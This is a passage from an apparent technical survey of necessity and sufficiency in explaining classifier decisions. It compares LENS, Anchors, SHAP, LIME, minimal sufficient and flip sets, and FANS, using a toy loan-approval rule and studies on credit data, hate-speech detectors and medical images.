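Watson and colleagues also say that their necessity measure adds information entirely lacking in Anchors, which is an overstatement for a single rule. Recall is coverage times precision divided by the approval rate, so if we measure all four on the same cases, choosing the rule with the highest coverage among those with nearly perfect precision is almost the same as choosing the one with the highest recall. LENS does add the list of alternative rules and their joint recall.

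Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, come from a method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the features. Let v(S) be the probability that the decision stays the same if we keep the features in S and redraw the others. Watson and colleagues point out that v(S) is the sufficiency of keeping S. The Shapley value of feature j among d features is then a weighted average of how much j adds to the sufficiency of each set of other features:

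φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S with j) − v(S)].

For the approved applicant who has all three features, v is 0.56 if we keep nothing, 1 if we keep her guarantor, 0.60 if we keep her clean record and 0.92 if we keep her high income. It is 1 for any two features or all three. The Shapley value of the guarantor is therefore

0.44/3 + 0.40/6 + 0.08/6 + 0/3 ≈ 0.23.

The values for her income and her record are about 0.19 and 0.03. With the guarantor's value, they add up to 0.44, the difference between certain approval and the 56% average. They don't show that the guarantor alone is enough for approval, or that her record and income together are enough, both of which LENS reports. Watson and colleagues quote an earlier complaint that there is no standard way to convert Shapley values into a statement about what a model does.

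Shapley values also depend on how we redraw the features we don't keep. We could draw them from the whole population, from people who resemble the applicant in the features we kept, or from a causal model of what would happen if we set the kept ones. This choice can change the explanation for real data, but the loan rule gives the same values each way because its features are independent.

### How LENS performed

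Watson and colleagues compared LENS with SHAP on 50 cases from the German credit data and 25 emails from a spam filter. For each set size from one to nine features, they took the features that SHAP ranked highest and the best set that LENS found. The LENS sets had higher precision at every size. However, LENS had a large advantage on this measure because it searches for sets with high precision, whereas SHAP averages over all sets. The result confirms that the features with the highest Shapley values needn't be the most sufficient set, but it doesn't show that people would find the LENS sets more helpful.

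They also ran LENS and Anchors on 100 inputs from the German credit data with a threshold of 0.9. Anchors returned a rule below the threshold for 14% of the inputs, and LENS never did. But with the default δ of 0.1, Anchors is guaranteed to reach the threshold only 90% of the time, and 14 misses in 100 could occur by chance if the true miss rate is 10%. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Watson and colleagues concede that Anchors might match LENS with a lower δ, though they expect most people to use the default.

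The most informative comparison is on film reviews, because it shows what each method actually returned. Watson and colleagues trained a neural network to label reviews as positive or negative and looked at some short ones, from which they had removed common words. The network wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" as positive. LENS replaced words with "plate", since the network treats the usual marker for an unknown word as positive. It found that "read", "forget" and "movie" together were sufficient for the positive label, and that replacing any one of them made the label negative. Anchors gave a rule of only two words, with a precision of 0.94. (The words are "read" and "movie" in the table of results, but "read" and "book" in the text.)

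Both answers can be right, because the methods replace words differently. Anchors varies the other words at random, while LENS always substitutes "plate". If "forget" matters when it is replaced with "plate" but not when it is replaced with most other words, LENS will include it and Anchors won't.

The other review was "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched", which the network correctly labelled as negative. Anchors returned six of its seven words. LENS found that "choose" and "even" were each sufficient alone, but also that replacing only "paul" turned the label positive. So "choose" is sufficient when the marker for an unknown word replaces every other word, but not when it replaces only "paul". Watson and colleagues call the prediction brittle. The example also shows that a claim of sufficiency is hard to interpret without knowing what values the other features could have taken.

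### Do explanations without causes mislead?

Watson and colleagues accuse Galhotra and colleagues of calling non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency "incorrect and misleading", and reply that such uses are common and legitimate. Their own framework allows logical, probabilistic and causal readings, depending on the context the user chooses.

Galhotra and colleagues made the narrower claim that existing methods for measuring a feature's influence, and methods that imitate a classifier with a simpler model, can produce incorrect and misleading explanations because they focus on correlation. They made a similar criticism of Shapley values. They also argued that every explanation method makes causal assumptions, stated or not, for example by treating features as independent when it varies them. They didn't say that the words "necessary" and "sufficient" have only causal meanings.

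In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) suggests that explanations based on association suit questions about the model itself, such as an auditor's, while someone who wants to act on an explanation needs a causal one. In his example, a bank lends to anyone whose income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. Customers with savings of more than a million take out a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box therefore gets a loan, so "has a box" would be a perfect anchor, with a precision of 1. But it would be absurd to advise a refused applicant to rent a box, whereas savings of 45,001 would guarantee her the loan.

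The example depends on who makes the decision. Beckers imagines a classifier that has learned to predict "loan" for anyone with a box, while the bank still decides by income and savings. If the bank let that classifier decide, renting a box would get her the loan. Non-causal sufficiency misleads her when the classifier only predicts someone else's decision, or when the feature is associated with approval but isn't one of the classifier's inputs.

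Causal sufficiency can also mislead. In the same example, an applicant's savings are 30% of her income plus an initial deposit. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 give her savings of 40,000, which is enough for the loan. If the bank tells her that her income and deposit are sufficient, she may think she can spend 20,000 of her savings, but the bank will refuse her if she does. According to Beckers, the definitions of sufficiency in Galhotra and colleagues and in Watson and colleagues are of this weaker kind, which sets some features and assumes that nobody interferes with the rest. He proposes that an explanation should also state which features the applicant must leave alone.

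Watson and colleagues accept that people planning real changes need to consider how features affect each other, and one of their experiments illustrates it. A classifier rated a 23-year-old man as a bad credit risk. When LENS treated his features as independent, the changes it listed included reducing the repayment period from 45 months to 30. When it used a causal model fitted to the data, they included being a year older, because age in that model affects several other features. (The threshold was zero, so the list doesn't show that any of these changes was likely to work.)

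The two sides therefore disagree less about causation than their wording suggests. Precision and recall describe associations when the context contains only observed cases. If it contains the results of interventions, precision describes the feature's effect on the decision. In both contexts, recall is an inference from the decision back to the feature.

### The cost of trying every combination

LENS is guaranteed to miss nothing only if it considers every combination of features. The version of the German data that Watson and colleagues used has nine features, which make 511 combinations. The full version has 20, which make more than a million, and an image with thousands of pixels has far too many to consider. These counts cover only which features to keep or change. The list of factors is even longer if the user also wants the new values that are easiest to achieve.

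In 2021, Watson and colleagues called this limitation "a feature, not a bug", since people can't use explanations with dozens of parts. That justifies reporting only short explanations, but the algorithm may still have to test many long ones to find that no short one works. The 2022 article drops the phrase from this discussion and argues instead that the problem is NP-hard (roughly, no known method solves every large case quickly) only in the worst case, and that a suitable order of preference can make it much easier. For instance, if the user prefers fewer features, LENS can skip every larger factor that contains one it has already accepted.

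This saves a lot of work when small factors reach the threshold. Under the loan rule, accepting the guarantor removes three of the seven combinations. If the bank instead required ten separate conditions and we set τ close to 1, no smaller combination would pass, and LENS would have to test all 1,023. Watson and colleagues say that people with appropriate preferences can always make the computation efficient. But the preferences were supposed to represent which explanations or changes the applicant would find most useful, and now they also have to suit the algorithm.

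Their other remedy is to group the inputs into larger units. For the spam filter, they divided each email into about ten parts, such as the sender, the subject line and the first sentence, and used LENS to replace whole parts. This makes a complete search possible. The search can show that the subject line was sufficient for an email to count as spam, but not which word in the subject line was responsible.

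## Keeping or removing parts of a single input

The hybrid cases that LENS uses are one way to run the *keep test*. In this test, we hold chosen features of an input fixed, draw new values for the others from a reference distribution, and see how often the decision stays the same. In the *removal test*, we draw new values for the chosen features, hold the others fixed, and see how often the decision changes. Researchers who explain single decisions often call features sufficient if they score high on the keep test, and necessary if they score high on the removal test.

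Keeping some features is the same operation as removing all the others. The keep score of a set S is v(S) from the Shapley formula, so the removal score of S is 1 − v(all features not in S).

The approved applicant has a guarantor, a clean record and a high income, and we again draw the new values from the whole population. Each feature has a removal score of 0, because the other two are enough for approval. If we remove her guarantor and her income together, her record alone keeps her approved 60% of the time, so their joint removal score is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

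### How the tests differ from PS and PN

PS starts from cases that lack both the feature and the decision. The keep test instead starts from an input that has both and measures how well keeping the feature preserves the decision. We can therefore compute a keep score for each of this applicant's features, even though PS is undefined for them once we consider her whole file.

The keep score has the same drawback as precision. The bank would approve some of the altered files anyway, so even a phone number that the bank ignores has a keep score of 0.56. A keep score means little unless we compare it with the rate at which the decision occurs when we keep nothing.

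The removal test is closer to PN. When the features don't affect one another, PN is the average result of removal tests on cases with both the feature and the decision, as long as we always change the feature to its other value. If we draw the new value at random, we will sometimes draw the old one again.

### A rule with three weights

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the two ideas with a model that returns 1 if 0.4·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ + 0.1·x₃ is at least 0.5. When all three features equal 1, the total is 0.6. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the total to 0.2 and changes the decision, so x₁ is necessary. Setting only x₂ or only x₃ to 0 leaves a total of 0.5, so the model still returns 1.

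No single feature is sufficient, because even x₁ contributes only 0.4. But keeping only x₁ preserves the decision in three of the four settings of the other two features, and fails only when both are 0. Keeping only x₂ or only x₃ preserves it in two of the four settings.

If all settings are equally likely, x₁ has a keep score of 0.75. Its PS is also 0.75, because no input gets a 1 without x₁. For x₂, the keep score is 0.50 but the PS is 0.33, because adding x₂ changes the decision for only one of the three inputs that lack x₂ and don't get a 1.

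All these figures depend on how common the settings are. If x₂ and x₃ were independent and each equal to 1 in only a tenth of cases, the keep score of x₁ would fall from 0.75 to 0.19, even with the same model and input.

### Features that LIME and SHAP rank high

Mothilal and colleagues wanted to know whether the features that popular tools rank as important are necessary or sufficient. They tested SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's decisions on altered copies of an input and treats the features with the largest coefficients as the most important. Trying every setting of every feature would take too long, so they used two programs that search for counterfactual explanations. They asked each program for n different ones and defined two scores:

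- The necessity of a feature is the share of the n that the program finds when it may change only that feature.
- The sufficiency of a feature is the share that it finds when it may change anything, minus the share that it finds when it must leave that feature alone.

The experiment used 200 inputs from each of three datasets about income or credit. In the German credit data, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. The sufficiency of top-ranked features was close to zero in two of the datasets. In the third, from the lender LendingClub, a loan grade assigned by the company dominated the model, but even its sufficiency was under 20% with one of the programs. Higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity, with some exceptions. In a model with over 200 features that predicts whether a hospital will admit a patient, changing LIME's third-ranked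 feature produced more counterfactual explanations than changing its top-ranked one.

Mothilal and colleagues conclude that important features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. This is strictly true, but their scores exaggerate the problem. A program allowed to change 19 of 20 features can nearly always reverse the decision, so almost any single feature would have a sufficiency near zero. They also compare each top feature with all the features outside the top three. Changing those other features reversed almost every decision in the German data, but there are 17 of them, so the comparison is uneven.

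The scores also depend on n, the number of counterfactual explanations requested. In the example with three weights, a perfect search would give x₁ a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0 when n = 1, but a necessity of 0.25 and a sufficiency of 0.75 when n = 4. Necessity falls because x₁ has only one other value, and sufficiency rises because only one input with x₁ = 1 gets a different decision. The LendingClub grade has seven levels, so a search that changes only the grade can find at most six of the eight counterfactual explanations requested. This may explain part of the drop in necessity that Mothilal and colleagues report as n increases.

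Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) avoided the search in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*. They studied classifiers that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas, and measured necessity by changing one feature at a time. For sufficiency, they copied a feature's value into cases with the opposite outcome and counted how many switched outcome, which is close to Pearl's probability of enablement. They too found that the rankings from LIME and SHAP didn't always match either score.

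They treat such mismatches as a weakness of the rankings because they hold that an ideal ranking would put first the feature that is both most necessary and most sufficient. But often no feature is both. Under the loan rule, a guarantor has the highest PS and the lowest PN, so no ranking could meet this ideal. A mismatch with one score may only mean that the tool's ranking follows the other.

### Sets that guarantee a decision and sets that can reverse it

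Some researchers avoid probabilities and count a set of features as sufficient only if keeping it preserves the decision *whatever* values the other features take. A *minimal sufficient set* is one from which we can't drop any feature without losing this guarantee. Other names for it are "abductive explanation", "sufficient reason" and "prime implicant". The counterpart for removal is a *minimal flip set*, or "contrastive explanation". We can reverse the decision by changing the features in this set, but not by changing only some of them.

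| Input | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal flip sets |
|---|---|---|
| Approved: guarantor, clean record, high income | {guarantor}, {record, income} | {guarantor, record}, {guarantor, income} |
| Refused: no guarantor, clean record, low income | {guarantor, income} | {guarantor}, {income} |
| Refused: no guarantor, default, low income | {guarantor, record}, {guarantor, income} | {guarantor}, {record, income} |
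| The weighted rule, with x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1 | {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} | {x₁}, {x₂, x₃} |

The second row corresponds to a worked example in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026). The rule in that example has the same form as the loan rule. The applicant's low income and lack of a guarantor together ensure her refusal, and changing either could reverse it.

In every row, each minimal sufficient set shares at least one feature with each minimal flip set. Either column determines the other, because the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the *minimal hitting sets* of the minimal flip sets, and vice versa. A minimal hitting set includes at least one feature from every set in a collection, and would miss one of those sets if any feature were dropped. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this relationship between the columns for classifiers in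 *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, by adapting a 1980s result about diagnosing faults.

If a set S shares no features with some flip set, we can hold S fixed and reverse the decision by changing the flip set, so S isn't sufficient. If S includes at least one feature from every flip set, the features outside S don't contain a complete flip set, so no change to them can reverse the decision, and S is sufficient.

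It follows that a feature belongs to every minimal sufficient set if changing it alone can reverse the decision, as with x₁. Likewise, a feature that is sufficient by itself, like the guarantor in the top row, belongs to every minimal flip set. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states the more general result that a feature appears in some minimal sufficient set exactly when it appears in some minimal flip set. In this all-or-nothing version, choosing between sufficiency and necessity never changes which features are relevant to a decision, only how we group them.

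The duality can also speed up computation. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding flip sets and then computing their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching directly for the smallest sufficient set, even though computing smallest hitting sets is NP-hard.

#### A possible change and a guaranteed one

A flip set only shows that some change to its features would reverse the decision. If income had many levels, for example, "income" could be a flip set even though a small raise wouldn't reverse the decision. The 2020 paper's abstract describes answers to "Why not?" as changes that guarantee a different prediction, but the paper's definition requires only that some change to the features would produce one.

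Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva therefore define a stronger kind of counterfactual explanation, which gives new values for some features and lists the features that must keep their present values for the new decision to be certain. For the refused applicant with a clean record, one such explanation is "a high income, as long as the record stays clean". Another is "a guarantor", which works whatever the values of her other features. Beckers similarly argued that an explanation should state which features an applicant must leave alone. Ignatiev and his co-authors computed these explanations for tree ensembles and neural networks with a practical amount of computation, and the explanations generally needed no more changes than those from popular programs that return a single altered input.

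All of these definitions treat every combination of values as possible, including combinations that never occur. Suppose nobody with a high income has a recent default. A high income would then guarantee approval for every real applicant, but {record, income} would still count as the minimal sufficient set because the definitions also consider high-income applicants with a recent default. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) revises the definitions to account for such constraints, in part to remove superfluous features like the clean record here.

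The guarantee also fails if there is a single exception among millions of combinations. Anchors only requires a rule to hold with high probability, but the answer then depends on how likely each combination is.

### Part of a cause, or a whole one

Mothilal and colleagues took their definitions from Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation. In *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), Chockler and Halpern object that Mothilal's version of the necessity condition is stronger than the original. When features don't affect one another, Mothilal's version requires an explanation to include a complete minimal flip set, whereas Halpern's requires at least one feature from such a set.

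In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, three people can each vote for a candidate who needs only one vote to win, so voter A's vote guarantees the win. If all three vote, however, reversing the result requires changing all three votes, and A's vote is only part of a flip set. A's vote then explains the result by itself under Halpern's definition, while under the stricter definition only the three votes together explain it. If the other two voters each vote half the time, A's vote meets the stricter condition in only one of the four cases in which A votes, the one where nobody else does.

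Images are often like this election. A classifier might recognize a cat from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. Chockler and Halpern consider each of these a good explanation, but only all of them together would meet the stricter condition. The same would be true of a scan with two tumours, either of which would be enough for a classifier to report a tumour. A doctor could reasonably point to one of them as the explanation, even though the classifier would still report a tumour without it.

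Halpern's weaker condition avoids this result. But in the all-or-nothing case, Chockler and Halpern prove that every minimal sufficient set meets the condition if the features are independent and the decision can change at all. This is because, by the duality, a minimal sufficient set shares a feature with every flip set. In practice, then, their definition of a complete explanation is a definition of sufficiency. Mothilal's condition is separate from sufficiency, because it measures whether changing the features in the explanation would be enough to reverse the decision.

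#### Explaining "no tumour"

The two conditions also give different results when a classifier's output is negative. Chockler and Halpern consider a classifier that labels brain scans "tumour" or "no tumour", with a typical population as the reference distribution. Take one pixel from a healthy scan. Keeping it nearly always preserves the answer "no tumour", because few people in the population have a tumour. The pixel is also part of a flip set, because changing it together with its neighbours could create the appearance of a tumour. It therefore scores high for both sufficiency and necessity, although one pixel can't explain why a brain is healthy.

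The pixel would have failed Mothilal's stricter condition, because changing a single pixel almost never makes a healthy scan look like a tumour. It satisfies the weaker condition, and Chockler and Halpern don't mention this drawback.

They trace the problem to the rarity of tumours and propose changing the reference distribution instead, so that it includes only scans from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour. They also propose requiring both scores to be very close to 1. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people in the general population has a tumour, but 300 in 1,000 suspected patients do. Keeping an uninformative pixel would preserve "no tumour" 99.9% of the time in the general population, but only about 70% of the time among suspected patients. To get close to 100%, an explanation would have to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites.

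A simpler explanation could use a net of healthy pixels, spaced so closely that even the smallest tumour would cover one of them. Chockler and Halpern have not built a program that finds such explanations, and they say that no existing tool can explain an absence. Most tools rank pixels by importance and add them one at a time, but a tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so there is no obvious order for adding them.

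### Two kinds of false alarm in hate-speech detection

The best evidence that the keep and removal tests reveal different things comes from text classifiers. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "I hate women". For a good hate-speech detector, the word "women" should have fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but low sufficiency, because just mentioning women isn't hateful.

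Balkır and colleagues adopt the definitions of PN and PS that Galhotra and colleagues used, but what they compute is closer to the removal and keep tests:

1. For necessity, they hide a random set of words that includes the one they are studying. For sufficiency, they hide a random set that leaves that word in place.
2. A language model fills each gap with one to seven words.
3. They run the classifier on the new texts. The necessity score is how often replacing the word, along with any others in the set, changes the decision, giving more weight to texts with few replacements. The sufficiency score is how often the original decision survives, compared with a baseline and giving more weight to texts in which few original words remain.

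The language model that fills the gaps was trained only on harmless comments. If it had also been trained on abusive ones, it might have filled the gaps around the word "Muslims" with abuse, making the word look sufficient when the abuse had caused the classifier's decision.

They trained two classifiers on each of three datasets, one to detect hate speech and the other to detect abuse in general, which needn't target a protected group. They then calculated scores for the words that name the target in openly hateful sentences about women or Muslims, and compared these scores with the classifiers' errors on other sentences.

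The classifier wrongly flagged more neutral or positive sentences about a group, such as "I love [group]", when the word for that group had high sufficiency. The table gives the average sufficiency of each word and the share of these sentences that the classifier flagged.

| Dataset and target of detection | "Women": sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged | "Muslims": sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
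|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

Across the 12 pairs of figures, the correlation is about 0.95. Five of the six classifiers flagged most harmless sentences about Muslims.

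*Low* necessity was associated with a different error, flagging abuse of people or things that aren't protected groups, such as "Artists are parasites to our society" or an insult aimed at cauliflower. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both words (0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims"). It flagged 45% of the abuse aimed at groups such as professions, 72% of that aimed at individuals and 37% of that aimed at objects. The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest necessity (0.96 and 0.97) and flagged 2% or less of each. The classifiers in between follow the pattern less closely. For example, the Vidgen abuse classifier had higher average necessity than the Davidson hate classifier but made more of these errors overall.

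(For a classifier trained to find abuse in general, flagging an insult to an individual is arguably correct. As Balkır and colleagues predicted, necessity was lower for the abuse classifiers than for the hate classifiers in five of six comparisons.)

A single importance score can hide differences in sufficiency. SHAP gave the word "Muslims" nearly the same score for the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37. The word's sufficiency was 0.82 for Founta and 0.41 for Davidson, and the classifiers flagged 78% and 22% of the harmless sentences about Muslims, respectively.

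The close match between sufficiency and false alarms isn't too surprising, since keeping the word "Muslims" and filling the rest of a sentence with harmless text produces much the same kind of sentence as those in the harmless test set, so the sufficiency score measures nearly the same error. It is still useful because it needs only the hateful sentence, a classifier and a language model, so no one has to write the harmless sentences by hand. The language model also produced replacements that the hand-written tests don't cover, such as "I hate surprises".

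### What to put in place of the removed parts

Neither test gives a definite result until we choose what replaces the features we remove. Suppose the bank approves an applicant who has a clean record and a high income but no guarantor. We could replace the removed features with their least favourable values, values from the whole population, or values from refused applicants.

| Replacement values | Clean record: removal score | Clean record: keep score | High income: removal score | High income: keep score |
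|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole population | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Refused applicants | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

This applicant would lose her loan if she lacked either feature, but her clean record has a removal score of only 0.10 when we draw from the whole population, because nine times out of ten we replace it with another clean record. The scores in the bottom row are far apart because most refused applicants have a clean record but a low income. All three choices are defensible, but they measure different things.

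*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity relative to a reference distribution that the user chooses. A set of features is necessary if replacing its values with draws from that distribution brings the model's average output close to what it would be if we replaced every feature this way.

The choice of what replaces the removed words can change necessity scores substantially while barely affecting sufficiency scores. Balkır and colleagues first filled the gaps with text, then repeated their experiment using the marker for a hidden word in BERT, the language model behind their classifiers. All 12 necessity scores fell. For example, the necessity of "women" for the Founta abuse classifier dropped from 0.54 to 0.19. The sufficiency scores changed by at most 0.01.

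One possible reason is that "I hate" followed by a blank still looks like an attack on somebody, whereas "I hate surprises" doesn't. When sufficiency is measured, the group's name appears in harmless surroundings whether the other words are neutral or blank, but the close agreement is still surprising, and Balkır and colleagues don't explain it. They point out that the overall trends stayed the same, and the classifiers did keep much the same order. But using a cut-off of 0.5 to decide whether a word was necessary would have led to a different conclusion about that classifier.

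#### Realistic replacements and unrealistic ones

Blanking out or deleting features also produces inputs unlike any in the classifier's training data. If the decision changes, we can't tell whether that is because the missing feature mattered or only because the input was unfamiliar.

Realistic replacements have the opposite problem. Balkır and colleagues first tried filling gaps with BERT, but it kept producing the same few common words. They also cite a finding that BERT predicts a hidden word correctly about half the time. Because BERT often restores a predictable word, that word gets a low necessity score however much the classifier relies on it, as the clean record did. The researchers then drew replacements only from harmless text, which is realistic but seldom restores what they removed. This works because hate speech has an obvious neutral opposite, but it is less clear what the neutral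 opposite would be for a class such as "cat".

Chockler and Halpern show that the range of images in the reference distribution matters too. Suppose it contains only pictures in which the whole cat is visible. Removing a small cat's head might never change the label, because the body is still visible, so the head would have a necessity of zero. If we add pictures in which everything but the head is hidden, its necessity becomes positive. They also concede that pixels are not really independent. If a group of pixels shows a cat's ear, there should be an eye somewhere below it, so replacing one without the other produces an unrealistic picture.

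Researchers often use altered images to judge explanation methods as well as to produce explanations. In the *deletion* test, they remove an image's pixels in order of claimed importance and measure how fast the classifier's confidence falls. In the *insertion* test, they add the pixels in the same order and measure how fast it rises. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHAPE, a method that hides random patches of an image and scores each pixel by how much the output shifts when that pixel is hidden. Most of its heat maps look like meaningless splotches, yet on three image classifiers SHAPE beat the popular GradCAM method on both tests and did about as well as RISE, which scores the pixels left visible instead. On one classifier, SHAPE scored 0.844 on insertion, where higher is better, against 0.687 for GradCAM.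 On deletion, where lower is better, it scored 0.088 against 0.174.

Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues take this as evidence that the tests are flawed, since people find GradCAM's maps more sensible. But a map that people can't read can still correctly show which pixels the classifier uses, because the classifier may use different parts of an image than a person would. A more serious concern is that SHAPE chooses its pixels by hiding parts of images, and the tests then score it on images with hidden parts. Its high scores may reflect how the classifier handles damaged images, and be only weak evidence of how it classifies intact ones.

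## Scores that join sufficiency and necessity

The keep test and the removal test each give every set of features a score, and the set that scores best on one test often scores badly on the other. Some researchers have therefore looked for a single score that is high only when a set does well on both. In *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) show why this is needed with the example of a fire that requires fuel, oxygen and heat. Those three together are sufficient for the fire, and they remain sufficient if we add the fact that a shop has sold out of ice cream, so sufficiency alone doesn't penalize a useless addition. Oxygen by itself is as necessary as all three together, so necessity alone doesn't penalize an omission.

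PNS solves only half of this problem, because it falls when a set leaves out a relevant condition but not when it includes an irrelevant one. The PNS of oxygen alone is the probability that fuel and heat are both present, which is lower than the PNS of 1 for oxygen, fuel and heat together. Adding the ice cream leaves PNS at 1, since there is still a fire when all four conditions hold and none when all four are absent. A joint score therefore needs a separate preference for small sets.

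### Preserving an output and erasing it

In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, Beepul Bharti, Paul Yi and Jeremias Sulam measure two gaps for any set of features S. Smaller gaps mean a better explanation.

- The *sufficiency gap* is the distance between the model's original output and its average output when we keep S and redraw everything else.
- The *necessity gap* is the distance between the model's average output when we redraw S and keep everything else, and its average output when we redraw everything. The second of these averages is the baseline.

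They then look for the set of at most τ features with the smallest combined gap:

α · sufficiency gap + (1 − α) · necessity gap.

The user chooses α. At 1 only sufficiency counts, and at 0 only necessity does.

The approved applicant who has a guarantor, a clean record and a high income has an output of 1. The baseline is 0.56 when we redraw features from the whole population.

| Set | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap | Combined gap (α = ½) |
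|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 0 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Clean record, high income | 0 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Guarantor, clean record | 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Guarantor, high income | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Her guarantor alone is sufficient. If we can choose two features, the combined gap is smallest for her guarantor and high income, because redrawing both leaves only her clean record fixed, and 60% of people with a clean record get the loan anyway.

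This answer is easy to misread because the set contains all of one route to approval and half of the other. If the bank told her she got the loan because of her guarantor and her income, she might well think she needed both, but she could have lost either one and still got the loan.

The necessity gap is also misleading when removing a feature pushes the output past the baseline. Suppose an approved applicant has a guarantor, a high income and a recent default. Without the guarantor the bank would refuse her, so her approval depended on having one. If we redraw the guarantor and keep the other two features, she gets the loan with probability 0.20. That is 0.36 below the baseline, so the guarantor has a large necessity gap and doesn't count as necessary. No set of fewer than three features has a smaller gap.

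#### How the two kinds of set are related

Bharti and colleagues prove that if a set's combined gap is ε, its sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and its necessity gap is at most ε/(1 − α). A small combined gap therefore guarantees that both gaps are fairly small, unless α is close to 0 or 1.

They also prove that a sufficient set and a necessary set must share a feature if both gaps are below half the distance from the original output to the baseline, and at least one of the sets stays within its limit whatever features we add to it. If the sets had no feature in common, keeping everything outside the necessary set would keep the whole sufficient set, so the output would have to be close to the original. But it would also have to be close to the baseline, because we had redrawn the necessary set, and the gaps are too small for it to be close to both. This is a graded version of the rule that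 every minimal sufficient set shares a feature with every minimal flip set.

If both sets stay within their limits when we add features, their union has a combined gap of at most ε. When one set contains the other, the union is the larger set. For the approved applicant, {guarantor} lies inside {guarantor, high income}, so the union is {guarantor, high income}.

Two further results relate the gaps to how much information the features provide about the label. Both assume that the model outputs the true average label for each input, and that we redraw the remaining features from their distribution given the ones we kept. Under these assumptions, the other features add little information about the label once we know a sufficient set, and they provide little information without a necessary set. Both results concern evidence about the label, not the features' causal effects.

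The other result concerns a game with two players, S and all the remaining features. The Shapley value of S is at least the distance from the original output to the baseline, minus the combined gap. The theorem is stated for any α, but the proof works only for α = ½. For the applicant's guarantor and income, the bound is 0.44 − 0.02 = 0.42, which equals their Shapley value in this game.

#### Brain scans and smiles

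Bharti and colleagues tested how much the choice of α matters, using a linear model of synthetic data and a classifier that predicts from Californian census data whether someone earns over $50,000. Both used ten features. For 100 new cases per model, they compared the best set of features at each α with the best set for necessity alone. With a limit of three features, the chosen set changed steadily as α rose, but with a limit of six, most of the change came as soon as sufficiency had any weight. The explanation therefore depends heavily on α, which the user has no obvious basis for choosing, although some of the changes may be between sets that score nearly the same.

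An exact search would take too long for images, so they trained masks that approximately minimize the gaps. One experiment used a classifier that detects bleeding in brain scans. The masks for sufficiency covered one or two of the bleeds in a scan but never all of them. In one patient, the mask covered only the bleeding in the left frontal lobe, although there was also bleeding in the right. The masks for necessity covered at least part of every bleed. A doctor who saw only the masks for sufficiency could easily overlook a bleed that the classifier had detected.

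Hiding all the bleeding in that patient's scan lowered the classifier's output to about 0.64, the same as for an average image. The region is "necessary" because hiding it brings the output down to this baseline, but with the usual cut-off of 0.5, the classifier would still have reported a bleed.

The other experiment used a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The sufficient region was the mouth, and the necessary region also included dimples and eyes. To see why the mouth alone wasn't necessary, Bharti and colleagues removed it and had a generative model fill it in based on the rest of the image. The new faces still had smiles. When they removed the larger region, half of the new faces had no smile.

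But this could happen even if the classifier used only the mouth, because the generative model can restore a smile based on the person's eyes and dimples. BERT caused the same problem when it restored predictable words in hate speech. The larger region shows where a face has signs of a smile, but not necessarily which of those signs the classifier uses.

In both experiments, several popular tools found sufficient regions, but none reliably found necessary ones. The comparison favours the new masks because Bharti and colleagues trained them to minimize the same gaps they then measured. Still, it shows that a heat map from one of these tools may miss some of what supports a decision.

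### FANS

FANS, a method introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2024, scores a set of features by estimating its probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). It treats *perturbing* the set as the cause and a changed prediction as the effect. To perturb a set, FANS gives each feature in it a probability of one half of being replaced by a standard baseline value. It then runs two tests, each with two stages.

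For PN:

1. Sample inputs from the data that resemble the one we want to explain on the features in the set, favouring those whose prediction changes when we perturb the set.
2. Perturb all the *other* features of these inputs instead, and count how often the prediction stays the same.

For PS:

1. Sample inputs that resemble the original on the other features, favouring those whose prediction stays the same when we perturb those other features.
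2. Perturb the set instead, and count how often the prediction changes.

The sampling corresponds to the first of Pearl's three steps, inferring the background conditions from what happened. FANS then adds PN and PS, weighted as in Pearl's identity. The result is roughly the probability that a prediction changes when we perturb the set and stays the same when we perturb everything else.

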